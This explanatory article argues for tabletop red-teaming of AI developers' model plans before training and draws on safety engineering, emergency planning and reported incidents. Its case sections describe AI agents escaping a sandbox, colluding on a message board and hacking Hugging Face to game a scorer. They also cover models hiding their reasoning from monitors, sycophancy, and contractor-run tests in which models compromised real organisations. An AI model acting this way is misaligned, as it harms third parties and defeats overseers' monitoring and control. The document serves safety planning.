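# Tabletop red-teaming of plans for AI models before they are built

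## What a tabletop exercise on a model plan is

A tabletop exercise on a model plan is a facilitated discussion, held before training begins, in which a group looks for ways an AI developer's plan for a new model could fail. It combines the older practices of tabletop exercises, in which people talk through a scenario or plan without operating any real system, and red teaming, which is the deliberate search for ways a plan, organisation or system fails. The model plan is the developer's written intentions for the model: its purpose, data, training method, test environments, safeguards and tests, and who decides what.

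A facilitator runs the session, keeps time and draws out dissent, but does not defend the plan. The group produces findings, each consisting of a failure mode (a specific way things can go wrong), its cause, and the part of the plan it affects.

Suppose the plan for a coding model includes a reinforcement learning (RL) run, a stage of training in which the model acts, receives a score, and is adjusted toward higher scores. The score is the share of automatic checks that the model's code passes, and the plan lets the model edit the folder that holds those checks. A participant points out that the model could raise its score by rewriting the checks. The group can find this problem before any model is trained and fix it by changing a line of the plan, but discussion can't establish whether a particular model would actually rewrite the checks.

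A tabletop exercise also differs from an audit. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how developers could support their claims about their systems, describes auditing as comparing an organisation's conduct with principles, regulations or norms. The participants in the example found a problem that would arise even if everyone followed the plan exactly.

### Where the exercise falls in a model's life

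A large language model passes through roughly five stages. During design, staff write the plan for the model. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of it. Reinforcement learning (RL) then shapes how the model acts. During internal deployment, the developer's own staff or systems use the model, before or without a public release. At release, outside users get access to it. These stages can overlap, since staff may already be working with one version while a later version is still in training.

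| Stage | What exists to examine | Checks that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The model plan, and experience with earlier models | Tabletop exercise and other reviews on paper |
| Pretraining | Partly trained versions of the model | Evaluations of those versions |
| RL | A model whose behaviour is still shifting, its training environments and scoring rules | Evaluations during training, inspection of what the model does to earn its scores |
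| Internal deployment | A working model in the hands of staff | Evaluations, attacks on the model, monitoring |
| Release | A model in the hands of the public | Monitoring, further evaluations, response to incidents |

Pre-release testing means evaluating and attacking a trained model before the developer offers it to users. It comes late in the table and may overlap with internal deployment. METR (2025), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared developers' safety policies and found that they typically call for evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment. Even the earliest of these evaluations requires a model, and by then the developer has chosen the data and the training method and has begun to use the computing budget.

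### War games and emergency plans

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the format to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game developed by Georg Leopold von Reisswitz and his son. It says the Prussian army adopted the game in 1812. Blue pieces stood for the Prussians and red pieces for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the practice, dates the US military's formal use of the term "red team" to as early as the 1960s.

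Later military red teams spent less effort imitating an enemy and more arguing with their own side. After the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli intelligence set up a unit to challenge prevailing assumptions. In the 2000s the US Army opened a school at Fort Leavenworth that teaches officers and officials to bring contrarian thinking into planning. An exercise on a model plan draws more on this practice than on Kriegsspiel, because many of the failures it is meant to find can happen without an enemy.

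Emergency planners adapted the tabletop war game to events such as fires and power cuts. The standard American guide for computer systems is *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In the tabletop exercise it describes, staff meet in a classroom or in small groups, and a facilitator presents a scenario and asks questions. The participants discuss their roles, coordination and decisions without deploying any equipment. In a functional exercise, by contrast, staff carry out their duties in a simulated operational environment.

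Grance and colleagues also distinguish tests from exercises. A test applies quantifiable measures to a system or component, for instance by cutting its power, while an exercise checks whether a plan is workable. Exercises usually come before tests. The distinction fits AI development well because a model plan exists months before there is a model to test.

The US Department of Homeland Security has published its own exercise guidance since 2002 (*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program*, 2007). American emergency planners now sort exercises into two types. Discussion-based exercises include seminars, workshops, tabletop exercises and games. Operations-based exercises include drills, functional exercises and full-scale exercises, in which people respond in real time. Usage is looser outside the official guides, and Grance and colleagues acknowledge that some people call any discussion-based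 exercise a tabletop.

These guides supply vocabulary and procedure, but they are not evidence that a discussion finds faults in a plan for an AI model. They cover contingency plans, which tell staff what to do once something has gone wrong, so participants ask whether the staff could carry out the plan. Because a model plan describes how to make something, participants have to ask whether following it faithfully would itself cause problems.

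### Three uses of the same format

Tabletop exercises are already common in AI policy, but mostly for purposes other than attacking a developer's plan, such as rehearsing the response to an incident or exploring possible futures. People confuse these purposes because the exercises look much the same.

The *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, run by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, is a clear example of rehearsal. It consists of two exercises in which companies, federal agencies and international participants worked through security incidents involving AI systems. The organisers wanted to know who would share what information with whom, and how companies would respond as an incident unfolded in several steps. In the second exercise, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft playbook for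 collaborating in such incidents, and CISA used the exercise to improve it. The playbook was a shared plan for what many organisations would do after an incident had occurred, and it had no bearing on how any of them would train a model.

RAND Europe's exercises put governments in the same position. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, fifteen to twenty officials played members of a Cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model with government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. The second turn added an equally capable competitor that had few safety constraints and was open-weight, meaning anybody could download it, so any leverage the officials had over FlowGPT's developer was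 now of little use.

The officials lost time debating whether they faced a national crisis because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. These are useful findings about government readiness, but none of the issues that Shamir and colleagues list concerns how FlowGPT's developer had planned or trained it. The scenario gave the officials little reason to ask about that, since it began after criminals had obtained the finished model.

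AI companies run scenario exercises too. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported for the news outlet Axios that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that would cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The executives were planning for the public and political revolt that would follow, and Curi describes the main focus of this planning as a race to educate members of Congress.

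An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss and work through a range of scenarios, and said it does not treat the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Much of the rest of Curi's account relies on unnamed people, and it gives no details of format, participants or results. It does show how far the vocabulary has drifted, because Curi writes that the planning involves red teaming for worst-case scenarios, although the plan is largely political.

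Exercises that explore possible futures have a less specific purpose, which is to give participants a better sense of what might happen and in what order. Participants play governments, companies or even AI systems during an imagined period of AI progress. Rehearsals can involve forecasting too, as when the executives in Curi's report assumed that Democrats would move quickly against AI after the midterm elections.

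The uses of tabletop exercises can be distinguished most reliably by what each is meant to change. CISA's exercises contributed to an incident playbook, while a game about the future changes what its players expect. An exercise on a model plan is meant to change the plan. If the plan is unchanged afterwards, either the group found nothing or the developer ignored the group's findings.

### How "red teaming" came to mean attacking a finished model

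In AI, "red teaming" now usually brings to mind typing hostile prompts into a chatbot, but a wider, older meaning survived in the AI literature until quite recently. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described a red team as a team that attacks an organisation's systems and practices, and raised the question of how red teaming, or related practices such as tabletop exercises, might extend to AI problems in the physical and political domains. Two years later, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defined a red team exercise as a structured effort to find flaws in "a plan, organization, or technical system". It cited as an early example a guide to threat modelling, the practice of listing who might attack a system and how, often while the system is still a design.

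The 2023 US executive order on AI, as quoted by Feffer and colleagues, defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". The wording is close enough to the 2020 definition to suggest a common source, but "effort" has become "testing effort", and the definition no longer mentions a plan or an organisation. This narrower wording matched what companies were doing and gave it official standing. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) repeats the order's definition. It dates the company's own red teaming to the launch of the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022 and ties the practice throughout to the deployment of models.

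Feffer and colleagues then looked at what companies had disclosed about their red-teaming. They found six cases, including Microsoft's work on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4 and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. In all six, the attackers worked on a model that had already been built. The organisers of one exercise released 38,961 recorded attacks, which they could only have collected from a working model. The cases come from a search of public reports, so they may miss much of what companies do but don't publish. Still, Feffer and colleagues had asked at what stage each model was attacked, with design among the possible answers, and none of the six cases involved an attack on a design.

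Their main complaint was that nobody agreed on what the activity was for, what it should cover, or what should follow from it. They argued that offering red teaming as an answer to every worry about AI verges on security theatre. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, heard similar views at a workshop it held in December 2024 (CSET, 2025). Participants broadly agreed that AI red teaming involves adversarial testing, though some practitioners dispute this. The participants saw no established best practice. CSET adds that red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. It also objects that most exercises examine a single model in isolation, and suggests attacking whole systems, such as an app in which the model exchanges data with a search engine. Even this broader approach needs a system that has already been built.

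Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming was originally a way of thinking critically about a proposal before anybody approved it, and that a company that tests only what it has already built misses that purpose. They propose red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team asks whether the problem needs AI at all and makes those in charge state what the system must never do. At the design stage, it asks whether the proposed oversight would hold up under various kinds of failure. At the data stage, it looks at who could poison the training data, and during development it looks at how training choices could introduce biases or exploitable patterns. They also call for premortems before development begins, in which the organiser tells a group that the plan has failed and each member writes down why. They would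 keep attacks on the model itself as a complement to this work.

The historical part of the argument is fair as a description, but a word's original meaning is not evidence that the original practice works on AI. Majumdar and colleagues report no exercise of their own and no measured results. They also acknowledge that the lessons of cybersecurity may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Their seven stages fit AI products in general better than they fit a large developer's newest model, because neither an RL run nor internal deployment has its own stage.

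There is also a respectable case for the narrow meaning, because an attack on a finished model produces a prompt and an output that others can check, while a worry raised in a meeting produces only an argument. If the trouble with red teaming is vagueness, as Feffer and colleagues think, applying the term to seven stages could make it worse. A sensible solution is to name the target every time, as in "red teaming a model" or "red teaming a plan." The two activities compete for little beyond people's time, because red teaming a plan can start before there is a model to attack.

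### How few accounts exist

A brief search of the open literature in October 2026 found no account of an AI developer running a tabletop exercise on its own plan for a model it had not yet trained. The closest practice is OpenAI's use of written dissent on training plans, which does not involve a facilitated discussion. The preparedness exercises that OpenAI described to Curi might include model plans among their scenarios, but the company's statement is not clear on this.

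Such exercises may exist even though none were found, because companies have good reasons to keep them private. CSET notes that companies withhold details of tests even on finished models, to protect proprietary data and avoid helping attackers. Plans for future models are more sensitive still, so a company is very unlikely to volunteer a list of ways its next model might go wrong. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* warns that competitors who exchange research and development plans could run into antitrust law. It also observes that developers have an incentive to report good outcomes and keep quiet about incidents.

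The case for the practice therefore has to rely on fields that publish more, mainly safety engineering, emergency planning and experiments on groups. Each result from those fields needs its own argument for why it should apply to people planning an AI model.

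## Failures that show in a plan before a release test can find them

By the time a developer begins pre-release testing, some failures have already caused harm and others have become hard to undo. Still others fall outside what the testers chose to measure. Five classes of failure fit these descriptions, and reviewers can expose each one by asking a question about the plan.

| Class of failure | Question for the plan | Case |
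|---|---|---|
| Harm during training or testing | What could the model do to outsiders before anyone offers it to users? | Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 |
| Choices that are costly to reverse | Which decisions would take a new training run to undo? | Reduced monitorability of GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| Risks missing from the test plan | What does the training reward that no test measures? | GPT-4o update, April 2025 |
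| Unclear authority to stop | Who can halt a run tonight, and on what evidence? | Alert at OpenAI, 27 June 2026 |
| Dependence on outsiders | Which safeguards do other companies run, and who checks them? | Evaluations run with Irregular, 2026 |

Cases like these are easy to judge with hindsight. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight*, had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those who learned how it had ended judged that ending more probable than other readers did, even when he asked them to answer as though they didn't know it. So it matters, in each case, who wrote what beforehand and how closely it matched the event. Even a close match proves less than it seems to, because newspapers seldom report warnings that come to nothing. It is therefore hard to say how many false alarms a planning group would have had to sift through to find the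 true one.

### Harm during training and testing

In *AI Models Can Be Dangerous Before Public Deployment* (January 2025), METR argued that a developer can put the public at risk merely by possessing a powerful model or using it internally. Thieves might steal the model, staff might misuse it, or it might pursue goals that nobody intended, possibly while still in training. A test before release could come too late to prevent such harm, though it is early enough for a car or a toy, which mainly endangers the person who buys it. METR wanted developers to forecast what their models would be able to do, and to avoid building any that their safeguards couldn't handle.

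A case that closely fits this argument came eighteen months later, in July 2026, when OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to work through a task in many steps, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI explained in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) that the agents were trying to pass the evaluation.

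Three outside researchers, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted about 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had improvised, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mostly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI chose the period the researchers examined and could redact their text, but they said they had disclosed any redactions that were important to their conclusions.

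A release test could not have prevented this. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the damage, so no release test was due. The harm also happened during an evaluation, for which OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

METR's essay had named only the general danger, but METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was more specific. METR examined internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and judged that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR published this assessment before the attack, since its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June already includes it. But the *Frontier Risk Report* warned about rogue agents inside a company, and its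 summary does not forecast an attack on another company.

OpenAI also had its own evidence. On 8 May it accidentally gave an agent in a training run an impossible task, which depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent persisted and tried unsuccessfully to get around the network restrictions. Within a week other agents were leaving each other notes on a shared internal service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the time it happened.

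Suppose a group had met in April 2026, before any of these events, to attack the plan for this training and testing. It could have asked what a persistent agent would do with a task that has no solution. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The people who built the evaluation had claimed that some tasks might be impossible, although OpenAI doesn't say when they claimed this. It was also common knowledge in the field that models find unintended ways to score well, and OpenAI had published work on the problem a decade earlier.

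In a discussion, the group could plausibly have found that an agent stuck on an impossible task may use any service it can reach to get out. That finding is specific enough to change the plan. OpenAI could have screened out the hopeless tasks or given each agent its own copy of the service. The group probably wouldn't have guessed that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves, and it couldn't have known about undiscovered flaws in the shared software, but it didn't need to know either of these things to reach the finding.

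Following the existing rules might not have closed the gap. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for severe risks, required safeguards during development only for models that reached the highest capability level, Critical, which left out dangerous models that nobody had yet classified as Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) covered models deployed externally and only "in some cases internally". The case therefore shows that a failure can happen even when everyone follows the plan. It was also not an isolated event. METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

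### Choices that training makes hard to undo

A developer can withdraw a released model quickly. Training is much harder to reverse, as METR pointed out in the same essay, because someone could still steal the trained model even if the developer stopped training and using it. Many of the model's properties are also hard to change, so if a choice of data, reward or architecture turns out badly, the developer may have to repeat part of the training to undo the effects.

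Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a person or another model can monitor this text for signs of cheating. In the July 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and other researchers from across the industry described such monitoring as a useful but fragile way to oversee AI systems. They feared that further RL could make the written reasoning less legible, that training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to hide the rest, and that new architectures might not need to reason in words at all. They urged developers to measure monitorability and consider it when deciding how to train a model.

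Fourteen months later OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and disclosed that it was "less monitorable", according to a 9 September letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026). The senator's staff wrote that Astra showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored. They also cited warnings from safety researchers that technical changes in Astra could make it harder to repeat the kind of investigation that followed the Hugging Face attack. The staff argue for mandatory audits in the letter, so it is not a neutral summary.

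Korbak, Wang and Balesni give a similar account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter they wrote in October 2026 after OpenAI had fired them. They write that the monitorability of frontier models is degrading, and Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of the drop in Astra-class models. They have an obvious stake as dismissed employees who started the 2025 paper, but their account of the direction of the change matches what OpenAI itself disclosed.

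The Hugging Face case shows what a developer loses if it can't monitor a model's reasoning. OpenAI reviewed chains of thought and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. It also estimated that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

This case is the best documented of the five, because the warning was public, detailed and more than a year old, and OpenAI later hired the people who had started the paper. A planning group could have gone through the paper's list of dangers and asked which of them the plan for Astra would bring about. But the answer might not have changed anything. Korbak and colleagues don't say what caused the drop, and OpenAI may have foreseen it and accepted it in exchange for a more capable model. If so, an exercise would only have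 recorded the trade-off and who had agreed to it.

### Risks that nobody planned to test

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, in early May.

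The update had passed OpenAI's planned checks. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release evaluation that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because of the positive results. The training changes included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

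Much of what a planning group needed was already in writing. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) had found that people sometimes prefer a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one, and that models trained to predict human preferences do the same. OpenAI had stated in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, that they should not be sycophantic. It also acknowledged that its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Anyone who compared the training plan with the list of tests could have seen that the plan added a reward for users' approval and that no test checked for sycophancy, the best-known side effect of such a reward.

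Here too, the imaginary group might have missed the problem, because it would have had to pick sycophancy out of a long list of possible side effects. OpenAI wrote that each of the changes had looked beneficial on its own, so a group that reviewed them one at a time might have approved them all.

Monitored use of a model can also reveal what a test plan has left out, without anyone having to imagine the failures in advance. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* that OpenAI gave its staff limited, monitored access to a model built for long tasks, and the model misbehaved in ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI halted access and wrote new evaluations based on what it had seen. But this approach relies on the monitoring working and on the first failures being small, and OpenAI could not count on that in the Hugging Face case.

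### Nobody clearly able to say stop

A plan can provide for good monitoring but not specify who acts on an alert. A release test doesn't detect this gap, because the gap is in people's powers and duties and matters most during a run.

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Responders traced it to the cyber evaluation and saw that agents were using a shared service as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. Agents kept using the service heavily until it failed on 4 July. Responders took it offline the next day after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

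According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at that point about the message board or how much the communication between agents mattered. But one internal team had seen the board in late May, and the responders had seen it in June. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had hacked it, OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI took four days to find evidence that its own agents might have been responsible. It has conceded that, in hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

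The on-call staff may have made a reasonable decision with what they knew. Security teams get many alerts, and a cyber evaluation is supposed to produce activity that looks like an attack, so the plan needed to specify in advance what kind of activity would be too much and who would decide. The published rules dealt with larger decisions. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior OpenAI staff recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. That procedure is better suited to a product launch than to a weekend alert. After the attack, OpenAI adopted rules for when staff must pause a run.

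This may be the easiest of the five classes to find by discussion, because the group doesn't need a theory of how the model will behave. The group can imagine one alert and ask each person who they would call and whether they could stop the run without permission. If two people each think the decision belongs to the other, the group has found a flaw in the plan.

Finding a problem early helps only if someone acts on it. In September 2026, Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported in the New York Times article *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the attack. The employees worried that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during testing. According to a longer version of the article in the newspaper DT Next, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly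 as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety and took security reports and concerns seriously. He said it had internal channels for raising safety issues and had acted immediately on flaws that independent researchers reported. He also acknowledged "a need to move faster" in developing its security practices. In the article's account, he neither confirmed nor disputed the e-mail exchange.

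The reporters saw the messages, but the employees are anonymous and the full text is not public, so outsiders can't tell how precisely the warning matched what happened. The Times also discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Even so, the e-mails are the closest thing in these cases to a finding from an exercise, because people inside the company identified a weak part of the plan before it failed. If the account is right, OpenAI already had the warning that a planning session might have produced, but lacked a rule that somebody with authority had to answer it on the merits. A tabletop exercise would have the same weakness if it ended with an e-mail to busy executives.

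### Safeguards in other people's hands

Developers often hire other companies to build test environments, supply data or run evaluations. A developer's plan may then rely on a safeguard, such as an isolated network, that none of the developer's staff has checked. Release tests examine the model, so they don't show whether the contractor's network is as isolated as the developer assumed.

Irregular ran cybersecurity evaluations for several leading developers. In 2026, Semafor reported that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had reached the internet during Irregular's tests and compromised outside organisations. OpenAI wrote that these evaluations were supposed to be isolated from the internet and that a configuration mistake had let the models out. In one scenario, the models had to attack a fictional company whose name happened to match a real company's website. Meta's model broke into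 the real company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The models reached the internet without having to defeat any defences. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes most of the problems to internet access controls and explains that the models treated their real actions as part of a simulation. Irregular also argues that some tests need controlled internet access to be realistic, since real attackers use the internet. This is reasonable, but it makes the plan more important, because somebody has to decide which tests get internet access and check this before each run.

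Anthropic began reviewing its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. It stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified three incidents the next. Irregular, the contractor responsible for the environment, learned of the incidents from Anthropic, its customer, on 27 July. Anthropic's quick decision to stop is a welcome contrast with OpenAI's decision in June, although Anthropic's was easier to make because the Hugging Face attack was already world news.

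Very little seems to have been public beforehand. No published warning about Irregular's environments has come to light, and The Record noted that the company's own account didn't give the total number of incidents. But the advice relevant to the fictional company was very old. Eastlake and Panitz (1999), in *Reserved Top Level DNS Names*, set aside several endings for internet addresses, including ".test" and ".example", so that people could use them in tests and documentation without reaching a real site. An engineer reading through the scenario could have remembered this.

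A group can notice that the plan relies on isolation but nobody is assigned to verify it, though no discussion could have revealed that the network was misconfigured, because that was a fact about particular machines. The finding would lead to a short technical check on the day of the test. The group is more likely to notice the gap if it includes someone from the contractor, or at least someone who knows what the contract requires. One contractor's mistakes also affected three competing developers at about the same time, which none of them could have seen by studying only its own plan.

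### Is an early fix really cheaper?

People who recommend reviewing plans early often cite a rule from software engineering that mistakes cost far more to fix when they are found late. The classic source is Barry Boehm's *Software Engineering Economics* (1981). Boehm used data from companies such as IBM and TRW to plot the cost of correcting an error at each stage of a project. In large projects, an error in the requirements could cost about a hundred times as much to fix once the software was in use as at the start. The cost rose much less in smaller projects. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) put the ratio for small, non-critical systems at about five to one.

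In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2017), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues looked for the effect in records from 171 more recent software projects, carried out between 2006 and 2014. Problems that teams resolved in later phases did not take consistently or substantially more effort than problems they resolved soon after introducing them. Menzies and colleagues suggested that the effect may be a historical relic, or may occur only in certain kinds of projects.

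The two results are compatible if delay makes problems harder to fix in some kinds of systems than in others. The 171 teams all followed the Team Software Process, whose frequent reviews may have removed the worst mistakes early. Modern tools also make it much easier to change a program than it was in the 1970s. Nobody should therefore apply Boehm's factor of a hundred to a plan for an AI model. It makes more sense to ask how delay would make each type of failure harder to fix.

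A property that comes from training, such as poor monitorability, resembles a fault in one of Boehm's large systems. The developer can't find the line of code that causes it and change it, because training affects the whole model. A gap in the test list or the on-call rota is more like the problems Menzies and colleagues studied, since it takes about as much work to fix in July as in April. But developers can sometimes reverse a bad training decision quickly. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI could do so within days because it still had the previous version of the model.

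However, both studies measured the effort of repairing a fault, not the damage it does before it is repaired. Closing a network connection takes little work, whether or not a model has already used it to break into another company. For harm during testing, unclear authority and dependence on contractors, an early fix helps mainly by preventing damage.

OpenAI's recent experience gives a rough idea of the expense and disruption involved. After the Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might be dangerously capable, it paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned RL run on hold. Meeting the new security standards caused "significant costs and delays", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Only some of this resulted from acting late. The expanded monitoring, for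 example, adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and would presumably have added a similar proportion if OpenAI had introduced it in the spring. Acting late mainly added the investigation, the interrupted work and the harm to others.

### When an exercise pays for itself

A simple inequality puts these considerations together. An exercise is worth holding if

p × a × (L − E) > C + F

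Here p is the chance that the exercise reveals a real failure that the developer would otherwise have found late, and a is the chance that the developer then acts on the finding and prevents it. L is the cost of the failure if it is found late, including the damage it does, and E is the cost of preventing it early. C is the cost of the exercise, including any delay to training. F is the expected cost of changes the developer makes because the group worried about something that would never have happened.

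All the numbers below are invented. Twelve people spend two days each on an exercise, at $2,500 per person per day, so C is $60,000. Needless changes cost another $140,000 on average. An early fix costs $0.5 million and a late failure $10.5 million, and the developer acts successfully on half of the real findings. The exercise pays for itself if p is above 4%, or one exercise in 25. The table shows how much this threshold depends on the other quantities.

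| Invented situation | C + F | a | L − E | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | $0.2m | 0.5 | $10m | 4% |
| A late failure costs only twice as much as an early fix | $0.2m | 0.5 | $0.5m | 80% |
| The exercise delays training, at a cost of $1m | $1.2m | 0.5 | $10m | 24% |
| The developer acts on only one real finding in ten | $0.2m | 0.1 | $10m | 20% |

If the pattern that Menzies and colleagues found held for AI, and late failures did little damage before somebody fixed them, an exercise would rarely be worth the trouble. The case for exercises depends on *a* and on there being failures that force developers to repeat training or that hurt somebody. If the Times account is accurate, OpenAI's employees gave a correct warning that took almost no effort to produce, but *a* was close to zero.

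Nobody has measured p for exercises on AI model plans, and we can't estimate it from the cases above because they all come from plans that failed. A developer also shouldn't credit the exercise with finding a problem that a colleague would have spotted by reading the plan alone.

The size of L also depends on whose losses it includes. Hugging Face and the organisations compromised in Irregular's tests bore part of the damage but had no say in the plans. A developer that counts only its own losses will underestimate L, and will sometimes skip an exercise that would have been worth holding if everyone's losses were counted.

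## How an exercise is prepared and run

An exercise may take each participant two days, including preparation and writing up the results, but the session itself can fit into a morning. Nobody seems to have published a guide to exercises on model plans. A developer can put together a workable procedure from the American guides for emergency exercises and a method that RAND developed for the US Army. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes the RAND method.

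An invented case shows how the steps fit together. A developer plans to start a three-week RL run for a coding agent on Monday 2 November. The agent will practise in test environments that a contractor has built.

### Start from a decision

The organiser first chooses which decision the exercise should inform. In the invented case, the developer has to decide whether to start the run on 2 November as planned, start it with changes, or delay it. "Make the coding agent safer" would be a poor purpose, because the group couldn't tell which worries were relevant or when it had finished.

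The Department of Homeland Security wants objectives to be specific and measurable, and gives the example of a city whose staff must send a public alert within 15 minutes of hearing about a hazardous-material spill. Nobody can time an attack on a plan this way, but the objective can still be narrow. The organiser chooses to look for any way the agents could affect computers outside their environments during the three weeks, and to find out who could stop them.

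Grance and colleagues advise organisers to start preparing an exercise at least one month ahead, or three months for a large one, and to get managers to approve the exercise. The organiser starts in early September and books Tuesday 13 October, which leaves almost three weeks for changes to the plan.

### Get the plan in writing

Plans keep changing, so the organiser has to pick a version. Dewar and colleagues had this problem with an Army document that was still in draft, and dealt with it by using only what existed in September 1990. The coding-agent plan, as it stands on 1 October, includes these five lines:

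1. Environments: The contractor supplies 4,000 tasks. Each runs in its own sealed container, which holds a faulty program for the agent to repair.
2. Reward: The agent's score is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program passes.
3. Network: Agents may download software packages from a mirror, a local copy of public software libraries, which the contractor runs. They have no other connection.
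4. Monitoring: A second model reads every transcript and flags suspicious behaviour. The training team reviews the flags each working morning.
5. Stopping: The head of the run may pause training if serious problems arise.

Most of this is specific enough to attack. If the line about the network had promised only "secure environments", a participant could have replied only that security is important. Dewar and colleagues recommend looking for statements that reflect a choice. An army that stresses attack over defence must believe something about its future wars, but a promise to produce excellent soldiers reveals very little, because no army sets out to produce bad ones. Dewar and colleagues also warn that plans are less likely to reveal the assumptions behind difficult trade-offs if they are tentative or made without regard to resources.

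If the plan for a model is vague, the exercise's findings will be too, however good the facilitator is. The organiser should therefore send a vague plan back to its author before scheduling the exercise.

### Assumption-based planning

In this method, an assumption is a claim about the future that a plan depends on. The planners first list the plan's assumptions and pick out the important ones, those whose failure would force a significant change. They then ask which of these could plausibly fail within the period the plan covers. For each vulnerable assumption, they define a signpost, an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption is weakening.

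The last two steps produce shaping actions, which usually help keep an assumption true, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure. In his 2002 book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar explains the difference with the example of somebody who needs an unreliable car for a dinner date. Taking the car in for repair is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action. He calls the assumptions that the plan depends on "load-bearing".

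The test for importance can give odd results. Dewar and colleagues did not count the Army's expectation of fighting alongside other nations as an important assumption, even though the Army had spent a great deal preparing for it, because its operations would stay the same if it fought alone. They did count the assumption that the Army's long-range weapons would work, because its whole concept of operations would be in trouble if they didn't.

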